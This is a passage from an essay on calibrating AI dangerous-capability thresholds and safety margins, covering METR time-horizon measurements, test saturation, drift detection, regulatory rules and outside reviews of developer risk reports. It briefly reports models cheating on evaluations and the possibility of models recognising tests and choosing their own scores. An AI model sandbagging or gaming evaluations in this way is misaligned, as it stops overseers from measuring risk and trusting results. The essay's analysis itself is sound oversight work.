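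Even then, the developer has measured only the difference between a modest effort by testers and a larger one. The true gap could be wider, as it was in 2024 when better scaffolding raised the same model's score from 5% to 71%. A developer choosing a margin in advance would probably not have made it large enough to cover those 66 points. A margin is still useful for covering ordinary users with somewhat more time or better tools, but no fixed margin is enough if the model recognises the test and can choose its own score.

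## When models and their surroundings change after calibration

A cutoff can become unreliable even when nobody tries to game the test. Models improve between rounds of testing, so a developer needs a margin that covers gains it hasn't measured yet. The developer also needs to notice when the test no longer measures capabilities well.

### The margin between tests

Suppose ability doubles every *τ* months, and the developer tests every *T* months and needs *D* months to analyse a result, report it and act. In the worst case, a model scores just under the alert threshold and the developer doesn't investigate further. By the time the developer acts on the next test, *T* + *D* months later, ability has doubled (*T* + *D*)/*τ* times.

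The score may also have been too low to begin with. If weak elicitation hid a factor *E* of the model's ability and bad luck hid a factor *M*, the model was already *E* × *M* times as capable as it looked. To act before danger begins, the developer has to set the alert threshold below the capability threshold by a factor of

2^((*T* + *D*)/*τ*) × *E* × *M*.

On a logarithmic scale, this is the growth rate times the combined length of the retest interval and the delay, plus separate allowances for elicitation and measurement error.

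METR's time horizon is a convenient scale for an example. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

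If ability doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, a two-month delay means that ability doubles twice before the developer acts, so growth alone requires a factor of four. A two-month delay is realistic. For example, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public page on May 8.

For measurement error, METR (2026) puts its usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. Elicitation is harder to estimate, but when METR (2026) ran one set of tasks with two sets of testing software, GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes with one and 6.0 minutes with the other, a factor of about 1.5. The full margin is then 4 × 1.5 × 2, or 12. If danger began at tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours (a level chosen only for illustration), the alert threshold would be a twelfth of that, or about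 14 hours.

### Which growth rate?

The four-month doubling time comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In January 2026, METR re-estimated the doubling time as 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

Growth may have sped up further since then. Based on an 11-week review of Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at the company, with a range from 1.3 to 3, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR measured this on an index of general capability, but if growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, the 89 days would shrink to about 47.

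| Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Full margin | Alert threshold if danger begins at 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2.4 times | 7 | 24 hours |
| 131 days | 3.6 times | 11 | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 4 times | 12 | 14 hours |
| 89 days | 6.7 times | 20 | 8 hours |
| 47 days (extrapolated) | 37 times | 112 | 1.5 hours |

The last row is a guess, and METR's range for the speed-up implies growth of anywhere from 12 to 300 times over eight months. But even at the 89-day rate, six months between tests looks too long. Testing every three months instead would cut the growth term from 6.7 to 3.3, which is probably easier than defending an alert threshold so low that every new model exceeds it.

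Past growth can also be a poor guide to the next model. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for Opus 4.5, the best model in January. The time horizon had more than doubled in two and a half months, whereas doubling every 89 days would have multiplied it by 1.8. Because capabilities can jump from one model to the next, a developer has to test large new releases as well as test on a regular schedule.

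Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a serious argument that these rates are too high for real work. It compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with records of how AI performs inside companies. Naam finds that models handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate, while the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds much slower growth at OpenAI than the extrapolation implies.

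The growth rate seems to depend heavily on how reliable the model has to be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, the success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures implies that the task length at which agents succeed 35% of the time rose from about 1.6 to 5.7 hours, a doubling in less than four months. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. (These are rough calculations from two points each, and the second involves a long extrapolation.)

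So the right growth rate to use depends on the threat. A hacker who can easily retry may only need an agent that succeeds a third of the time, so the fast rate applies. Someone following a laboratory protocol for weeks without knowing whether it has worked needs much higher reliability, and growth may be slower at that level.

A developer can't assume that a growth rate from software holds for biology, because METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times lower for operating a computer by sight than for software. Even within one domain, the improvement needed to multiply a time horizon by ten can vary. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks which take 30. A modest improvement could therefore carry a model from three minutes to 30, while going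 from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one. A tenfold safety margin thus gives much less protection in the first range than in the second.

The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which changed doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error mostly cancels if the developer sets both thresholds on METR's scale, but it doesn't cancel, and *M* has to be larger, if experts name a danger level in real working hours and the developer compares it with METR's figures.

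### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, which left its limit unclear. The 95% interval for that limit ran from 5 to 66 hours. This problem, called saturation, gets worse with each stronger model.

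METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. A model that solved three of five such tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because by January METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

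In the example with danger at 167 hours, the result would still have been useful as an alarm, since 16 hours is above the alert threshold of 14, but much less useful for estimating how long the developer had left. With the elicitation allowance, the upper end of the interval rises from 55 hours to about 83. That is one doubling short of 167, which would take about three months at the 89-day rate, and METR's result took about two months to appear.

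Later measurements were less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. According to R&D World, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Throwing them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

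The choice of scoring rule therefore changed the result by a factor of at least 24, twice the whole margin in the four-month example. With the alert at 14 hours, the model would have passed under METR's usual rule and been flagged under either alternative. A developer should decide in advance what to do when scoring rules give different results, and for a screen the cautious choice is to flag the model.

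METR's new set of tests, published in November, includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. These tasks are hard enough that stronger models don't get everything right, but people have to grade them, which takes longer and can lead to disagreement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

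A simple precaution would be to give every test an upper limit as well as a cutoff. Once a model's interval extended past the longest tasks the test covers well, a low score would no longer count towards ruling out a dangerous capability, and the developer would have to find harder tasks or treat the model as flagged.

### How detection falls behind

Bova and colleagues' formula for the chance of missing a dangerous system also covers tests that are better at some levels of danger than at others. Let *r*(*u*) be the detection rate at level *u*. For a system at level *y* and a threshold at *y*\*, the chance that testers fail to notice the crossing is

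exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*.

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level can reveal that the system has crossed the threshold. Passing a test below the threshold doesn't show a crossing, and the system fails any test above its true level.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on an ability scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. One group of testers has four times the detection rate of the other. The table gives the chance that each group still hasn't noticed that ability has crossed the threshold when it reaches 10.

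| Testing effort | Strong testing | Weak testing |
|---|---|---|
| Even across the whole scale | Almost 0 | Just under 10% |
| Falls to a very low rate above level 6 | About 10% | About 40% |
| Same fall, with the threshold moved above level 6 | Over 80% | Over 80% |

When testing is even, the strong group notices the crossing after ability has risen an average of 0.5 units past the threshold, and the weak group after 1.5. In the second row, the weak group's average lag is shorter, at 1.27 units, because the average leaves out the 40% of cases in which it never notices. A developer that judges its screen by how quickly past alarms came could likewise overlook the crossings that never raised an alarm.

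The last row is the most worrying for AI. A developer that raises its threshold to a level where it has few tests will get fewer alarms even if its models are no safer. But if testers put all their effort above the threshold, they lose track of models approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing harder tests with tests near the current frontier.

Their lag is measured in units of ability. If a team adds tests at a constant monthly pace and ability starts to rise twice as fast, the team adds half as many tests per unit of ability, so the detection rate per unit also halves. If that rate falls from 2 to 1, the chance that testers miss a system one unit past the threshold rises from 14% to 37%. Testing effort has to grow with the speed of progress to keep the miss rate the same.

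Anthropic's threshold for AI research may be a real case of lag. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had crossed the threshold, but METR's review then found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled as of October. Anthropic may have been right in August, and most of METR's reasoning about the cause is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether or when the models crossed the threshold. But an 11-week review takes almost as long as one doubling at the 89-day rate.

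### Recalibrating on a schedule

The most direct fix is to recalibrate at fixed intervals. METR's revision in January shows why this is necessary and how it can go wrong. METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

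OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes on METR's old tests and 121 on the new ones. A developer with an alert threshold of 120 minutes would have passed o3 before the change and flagged it afterward, although the model was the same. To avoid this, the developer should run both sets of tests on several models, work out which scores correspond, and convert the threshold before retiring the old set. METR changed its testing software at the same time, and made a similar comparison by running the same tasks on both systems. This let it attribute most of the shift to the new tasks.

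Converting the old cutoff to a new set of scores only links the two sets of scores. If the old cutoff was weakly related to real harm, the converted one will be too. Someone still has to repeat the human uplift trials occasionally with current models, and those trials are slow.

### Sequential tests

A sequential test shortens the delay by letting testers stop as soon as they have enough evidence. Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. In the 100-task example, suppose testers want to distinguish a dangerous model that solves 50% of tasks from a harmless one that solves 40%. They start with a ratio of 1, multiply it by 1.25 for each correct answer and by 0.83 for each wrong one, and stop when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit.

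For a miss rate of about 5% and a false alarm rate of about 10%, testers flag the model when the ratio reaches 9.5 and pass it when the ratio falls to 1/18. This takes about 98 tasks on average for a dangerous model and 118 for a harmless one, while a fixed-length test needs about 210 for the same error rates. Testers can check the result after every task without raising these error rates, but if they repeatedly check a fixed-length test and stop when the result suits them, errors become more likely.

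Even if the method cuts testing from four weeks to two, the margin's growth term falls by only about 10% at the 89-day rate. The method also assumes that 50% still indicates a dangerous model, so it can quickly produce a high-confidence result from an outdated calibration.

### Drift detection

Developers use drift detection to look for signs that a calibration is out of date. A common method is the cumulative sum chart, which dates from the 1950s. The developer uses the old calibration to predict each new result, then subtracts the prediction and a small allowance from the actual result. The difference is added to a running total that can't fall below zero. When the total passes a limit, the developer investigates.

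With common settings, the chart detects an upward shift of one standard deviation after about eight results on average, and gives a false alarm about once in 336 results. A factory that measures parts every hour collects eight results in eight hours, but a developer that runs one deep assessment per release, with a release every two or three months, needs well over a year, during which ability could double several times.

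The chart is therefore better suited to things a developer can measure weekly, such as how often models exploit flaws in a test or how well a quick benchmark predicts a longer one. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is an informal example, since the rise in cheating showed that a score no longer meant what it had for earlier models. But the developer needs data on harm to tell whether a model with the same score now poses more danger in the world, because a chart of test results can't show that.

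### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal risk control breaks down when new models differ from old ones. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, drops the assumption that they are alike and corrects itself after each error. Its rule is

*α*(*t*+1) = *α*(*t*) + *γ*(*α* − err(*t*)).

Here *α* is the miss rate the developer wants in the long run, say 5%, and *α*(*t*) is the rate it aims for when it sets the cutoff for dangerous case number *t*. The error err(*t*) is 1 if the screen missed that case and 0 if it caught it, and *γ* controls the size of the correction. With *γ* at 0.05, a miss lowers *α*(*t*) from 5% to 0.25%, which makes the next cutoff much more cautious. Each catch raises *α*(*t*) by 0.25 percentage points, so nineteen catches cancel one miss, which matches a miss rate of one in 20, or 5%.

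The guarantee follows from adding up the corrections. Over *N* cases, the gap between the actual miss rate and 5% equals the net change in *α*(*t*) divided by *γN*. That change can't become large, because *α*(*t*) can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If *α*(*t*) falls below 0, the screen flags everything, so no misses occur and *α*(*t*) rises. If it exceeds 1, the screen flags nothing, and the resulting misses push it back down. With *γ* at 0.05, the gap is at most 20/*N*, however the cases change over time.

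A developer would need 400 dangerous cases to be sure of staying within five points of its target, which already rules the method out for catastrophic hazards. The bigger obstacle is that the developer has to know err(*t*) promptly. If the screen passes a dangerous model, the developer may learn of the mistake only when someone uses the model to cause harm, which might take years or never happen. One such error could also be the disaster the screen was supposed to prevent.

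Worse, a developer might record every model that hasn't yet caused harm as a success. After 20 models with no known misses, the rule would loosen the screen by raising the working miss rate from 5% to 10%, even if several of those models were dangerous and nobody had noticed.

A developer could find some of the misses by studying a random sample of the models that passed more closely. If it studies one in four, each miss it finds represents about four among all the models that passed. The estimates would be noisy and only as good as the closer study. A developer could also let the rule lower the cutoff automatically but require a human decision to raise it. This would give up the rule's long-run balance and lead to more false alarms over time.

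The method makes more sense for frequent, minor errors that are discovered within days, such as when a misuse filter misses an ordinary scam. A developer could let those filters adapt while reviewing its thresholds for mass harm deliberately and on a schedule.

### Changes outside the model

A model's danger can change while its abilities stay the same, for example when defences improve. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed a record 423 security problems in its Firefox browser, having used Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities. A model that could exploit only those flaws would then be less dangerous to people who had installed the updates, but just as dangerous to everyone else. Nobody knows how many flaws remain. The fixes might justify a higher threshold for attacks on Firefox, but hardly for cyberattacks in general.

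Rival models can make any one model seem less important. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview in simulated attacks on company networks. A developer could then argue that releasing Mythos Preview more widely would add little risk, because attackers already had an alternative.

That argument is sometimes right about a single release, but it fails as a general rule. Suppose each developer may release a model that gives attackers up to twice as much help as the best one available, and five developers in turn release models that each give 1.5 times as much. Nobody breaks the rule, yet attackers end up with 7.6 times the help they started with. Measuring uplift against a baseline from a fixed year, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, avoids this. The developer can still report separately how much its own model adds.

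A lead over attackers can also shrink. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which had early access to Mythos Preview, first expected attackers to need six months to get comparable abilities, then shortened that estimate. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to sound urgent. Even so, a developer that relies on a six-month lead should review that lead as often as it reviews its test scores.

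Falling prices make existing abilities more dangerous. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a working attack on each independent attempt, an attacker who can afford ten attempts succeeds about 10% of the time. If the price per attempt falls tenfold, the same money buys 100 attempts, and the chance of success rises to about 63%. A developer that based its elicitation budget on what an attacker could afford last year has to update that budget, even for a model it has already cleared.

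### When to move a threshold

Since both models and the world change, a developer that never moved a threshold would sometimes keep one it knew to be wrong. Boulanger and Idriss were right to revise the shaking values for the Haicheng sites rather than keep the old ones for consistency. METR's time horizons also changed, because the new tasks were better.

Critics accuse AI companies of moving thresholds when a model is about to cross them. Bova and colleagues list a version of this among the barriers to good testing. Under a tight deadline, people dismiss the first warnings as false alarms and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. They may also add tests designed to support that decision, which makes later estimates worse, and they could be entirely sincere throughout.

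Outsiders can check when the evidence for a threshold change arrived, even though they can't know the motives behind the change. An uplift trial finished in March is a good reason to change a threshold in April, even if a model is close to the threshold. A change made without new evidence, after staff have seen a model's score, deserves much more suspicion. A change justified on the grounds that the old threshold was always badly worded falls in between.

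The direction of changes over several years is also informative. If better evidence were equally likely to loosen or tighten a threshold, six changes would all loosen it only 1.6% of the time. This comparison isn't entirely fair to developers that set their first thresholds very cautiously, as METR advised, because those thresholds should loosen as knowledge improves. Such a developer should still be able to name a finding that would have made it tighten the threshold.

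A developer that raises an alert threshold should also be able to show which term in the margin formula shrank. It might now test every three months instead of six, or it might have measured the elicitation gap and found it smaller than expected. If its estimate of the doubling time has meanwhile fallen from 131 days to 89, the allowance for eight months of growth is enough by itself to lower the threshold by almost half. To raise the threshold anyway, the developer has to show that improvements in other terms more than offset this.

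The best safeguard is probably to run the old rule alongside the new one for a while and publish both results. If the results differ only for the model awaiting release, outsiders will know to scrutinize that case.

Anthropic's research threshold would have been a good candidate. The July revision excluded a steady pace of progress, which was a reasonable clarification if the danger comes from acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the review that the threshold "has already been crossed". To its credit, Anthropic invited that review, but it also redacted much of the evidence, so the public can't judge for itself whether the threshold has been crossed under either wording.

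## Writing down the margin and the reasons for it

A developer that sets a threshold low to be safe should record how low it is, why, and what would change the developer's mind. Without this record, even an unredacted risk report would help outsiders little.

### What goes in the record

The record should first describe the hazard concretely enough for a specialist to disagree with the description. It should then describe the test, including its version, the tools and number of attempts the model gets, and the scoring rule, since any of these can change a score by more than the safety margin. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic advised developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their test configurations so that others could reproduce the results.

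The cutoff needs a stated probability and a sentence explaining what it is the probability of. It also needs the developer's best estimate beside it, because a reader who sees only the cautious figure can't tell whether the developer added two points of caution or 20. If the developer lists the size of each cautious allowance and the evidence for it separately, a reviewer can spot any that were counted twice.

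The expected number of false alarms shows the downside of caution. In a reply quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic that keeping misses very low in the company's biology filters means blocking so many harmless requests that biologists joke about it and competitors advertise more permissive models. Outsiders could judge that trade-off much better if they knew both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

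Finally, the record should give the date or event at which it expires and name the people who may change it. The short example below uses an invented test and invented figures.

| Entry | Sample record (invented) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model gives a novice with basic biology training significant help in making a known pathogen |
| Danger level | A true success rate of 50% with strong elicitation; median of nine experts' estimates, which range from 40% to 65% |
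| Test | 100 independent laboratory-planning tasks, version 3; model without refusals; one attempt per task |
| Cutoff | 29 correct answers |
| Stated probability | 95% chance of flagging a model now if it will be exactly at the danger level by the next test |
| Best estimate | Such a model would score 39 today |
| Allowance for elicitation | 6 points, with a standard deviation of 4; measured on five earlier models |
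| Allowance for growth | 5 points; the largest gain in any three months of the past year |
| Expected false alarms | About 6 of the next 20 model versions, each needing two weeks of closer study |
| Valid until | June 30, 2027, or earlier if tasks leak, a model gains more than 5 points between tests, or a new method adds more than 6 |
| Who may change it | The safety committee may lower the cutoff at once; raising it takes new evidence and an outside reviewer's agreement |

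A reader can redo the arithmetic. Subtracting 6 points for elicitation and 5 for growth from 50 gives the best estimate of 39. The score has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points because of luck in the choice of tasks and differences in how models respond to elicitation. A cutoff of 29 is the highest that a model expected to score 39 would reach at least 95% of the time, while a cutoff of 39 would miss that model almost half the time.

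The false alarm figure assumes that ten of the next 20 versions solve about 20% of the tasks and the other ten solve about 30%. The screen would have a 2% chance of flagging each weaker version and a 62% chance of flagging each stronger one.

Readers can also use the record to find the weak points easily. The 95% chance of flagging a model in time assumes a particular danger level, and the experts disagree about that level. If the lowest estimate of 40% is right, the chance is only about 53%. Raising it back to 95% would require a cutoff of 19, which would flag almost two-thirds of the models that solve 20% of the tasks.

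The elicitation figure is also uncertain. With only five models, a measured standard deviation of 4 points is compatible with a true value above 9, which would require a cutoff of about 22. A reviewer might reasonably ask the developer to measure more models before debating other points.

A developer could fill in every row and still have a bad test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about documentation checklists in general and proposes replacing them with a "Validity Case", in which the institution would have to support its claim with evidence, rely on the claim only as far as that evidence goes, and give others an effective way to challenge and correct it. The sample record states its limits, which helps the developer avoid relying on the claim beyond the evidence. But it can't show that planning tasks have much to do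 with making a pathogen. Showing that would take something like the uplift trials.

### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission has asked for much of this since July 2025, when it published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. They then apply a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

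The margin has to account for several ways an assessment can go wrong. The Code lets companies choose the method, so the second column below is only a suggestion.

| What the margin must allow for | How a developer could estimate it |
|---|---|
| Capability gains after the assessment | Growth rate multiplied by the time until the developer can next act |
| Weak elicitation | Extra points from larger budgets and better tools |
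| Errors in similar past assessments | Share of earlier rule-outs that later evidence overturned |
| Safeguards that fail | Share of harmful requests that get through, in tests and in actual use |

The margin formula for growth between tests already covered capability gains and elicitation. A developer's track record is a useful addition because it can expose mistakes that nobody thought to model, but it takes a long time to build. If a developer had made ten independent rule-outs, and later checks of all ten had overturned none, it could say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below 26%.

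Safeguard failures matter most once a model is past the capability threshold, because the developer then relies on safeguards to prevent harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 didn't run on these chats until April 2026. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the harmful requests it checks but doesn't cover 5% of the traffic. If harmful requests are spread evenly across the traffic, about 6% get through, six times what the developer expects. If an attacker finds the gap and sends requests only through it, the filter stops none of them.

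Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be "appropriate" but sets no number for it, and companies may express the risk itself in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely". Setting a single number for every test would have been a mistake, for the reason Finkel gave against using the same safety factor everywhere. But the Code could have required each company to state the probability its margin aims for. Without that requirement, one company could subtract 2 points and another 20, and both could call their margin appropriate.

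Other measures cover most of the remaining entries in the record. Before a company puts a model on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report containing:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision
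- the test results, with the elicitation methods, scoring rules and any human comparison scores
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

The company must update the report when something seriously undermines the report's justification. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update must include a changelog with reasons. The framework, which is the company's general policy, must estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, so outsiders have a forecast to check.

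The AI Office gets the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. Companies only have to publish a summary if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. A company could therefore follow the Code fully without the public learning the size of its margin.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the EU's AI Act. Its duties have applied to providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to fine them for breaches from August 2026. The Code is best understood as an approved way of meeting those duties. A provider that doesn't sign it, or that ignores Measure 4.1, isn't automatically breaking the law, but it has to convince the Commission that it complies in some other way.

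### A template and two state laws

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company's policy might look like under these rules. METR wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer and marked which passages come from the EU Code, California's SB 53, or neither. METR doesn't present it as a recommendation and warns that the example safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers.

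The example for cyberattacks is much more specific than most company thresholds, and a tester can check whether a model meets it. A model reaches the tier if, with good elicitation, it can solve attack challenges that take a median human expert eight hours, with 50% reliability. The 50% is the model's success rate, not the chance that a test will catch a dangerous model, so the developer still needs a margin. If it used the twelvefold margin from the time horizon example, its alert threshold would be at tasks that take the expert 40 minutes.

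The template also has the developer run light tests each time effective compute doubles, followed by a bracketed note telling the developer to add its reasons for that trigger. METR is right to leave the reasons blank, since a company that copied the trigger without knowing why it was chosen couldn't defend or sensibly revise it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure than the EU Code does. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far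 as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The law requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds, but it doesn't require a cutoff, a margin or a probability. Even "our experts weigh all the evidence" would count as a description. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, the penalty may discourage companies from publishing numbers.

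New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Both states could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring every company to include a few specific entries, such as the stated probability and the expiry date.

### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a stricter rule under which developers would have to list and justify every important assumption behind their tests, and outside experts would review the justifications. For tests of an existing model, the main assumptions are that the developer has considered all the relevant threats, that a model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous task, and that the testers have drawn out the model's abilities well enough.

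The assumption about proxies is demanding, because a low score rules out danger only if success on the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. A model that can't plan a cloning experiment would fail the proxy, but a novice might still succeed if the model can tell them where to order the finished product. To justify the assumption, the developer has to argue that no such shortcut exists, because attackers are motivated to look for one.

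Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. An alert threshold works only if the warning ability appears long enough before the dangerous one for a test to take place in between. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently guarantee this, since both abilities might come from the same improvement and appear together. The sample record's 5-point allowance for growth depends on the same assumption.

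Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, a regulator could halt development when a test reveals unacceptable danger or when a developer can't justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". The proposal is hard to accept as it stands. Barnett and Thiergart think several assumptions currently lack adequate justification, especially for models that act on their own, so a strict regulator would have to stop most frontier development immediately. They might welcome that, but a government unwilling to do it could end up approving weak justifications to avoid a shutdown.

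The requirement to declare assumptions is worth adopting even without the automatic halt. A regulator could respond to a weak assumption with a larger margin, a shorter expiry date or stronger safeguards, and keep the halt for cases where none of these would be enough. Declaring assumptions, like the explicit defaults the National Research Council argued for in toxicology, would at least make it harder to choose a convenient assumption quietly.

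Anthropic already does some of this. Its August 2026 risk report has a section on the limitations of its argument about misalignment, such as the possibility that Anthropic's models recognise tests more often than the company believes, or that their abilities change suddenly with scale. Attaching even a rough number to each limitation would let readers see which ones could overturn the conclusion.

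### How complete are company frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

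The gaps were largest in the entries a reader needs to check a cutoff. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, mostly because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. No company scored above 10% for numerical targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum attack success rate.

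OpenAI was a partial exception. Its threshold for AI self-improvement includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. This describes a level of danger rather than a test score, but an outsider could at least argue about whether OpenAI had reached it.

Companies can also remove thresholds. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. The model's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework, and the final version, released in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI may have had a good reason for removing them, such as a flaw in the tests, but without a changelog nobody outside the company can tell.

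The scores have limits. SaferAI graded what companies had promised, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that was too high to catch anything, while one with careful internal records but a short public policy would score badly. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the third-ranked framework, and it graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has since been replaced. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the current policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust it to do the right thing.

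### Outside reviews of risk reports

A reviewer with access to internal evidence can check much more than a reader of the public policy can. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, starting with a pilot in October 2025. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the company that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

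Later reviews distinguished more sharply between a conclusion and the evidence for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to cover them.

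Part of the evidence came from surveys of Anthropic's staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses how difficult it is to get calibrated answers this way. A developer could partly check its staff's calibration by also asking them for predictions that it can verify within weeks, such as how long a project will take with and without the model.

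The August 2026 risk report got a similar reception. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

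How long a conclusion that risk is low stays valid depends on the reason for it. If the reason is that safeguards work, the conclusion can still apply to a stronger model as long as the safeguards hold, but if the reason is that the models aren't capable enough, it may expire with the next release. A public statement that risk is "low" doesn't show which reason applies. To record when the conclusion expires, the developer would have to decide which reason it is relying on.

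In November, METR looked at automated research again. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But a developer that denies crossing the threshold because the risk is low loses the time the warning was meant to provide.

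The terms of these reviews have improved. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their review. It did neither, and they didn't change their conclusions. For the November review, METR had much more access to internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

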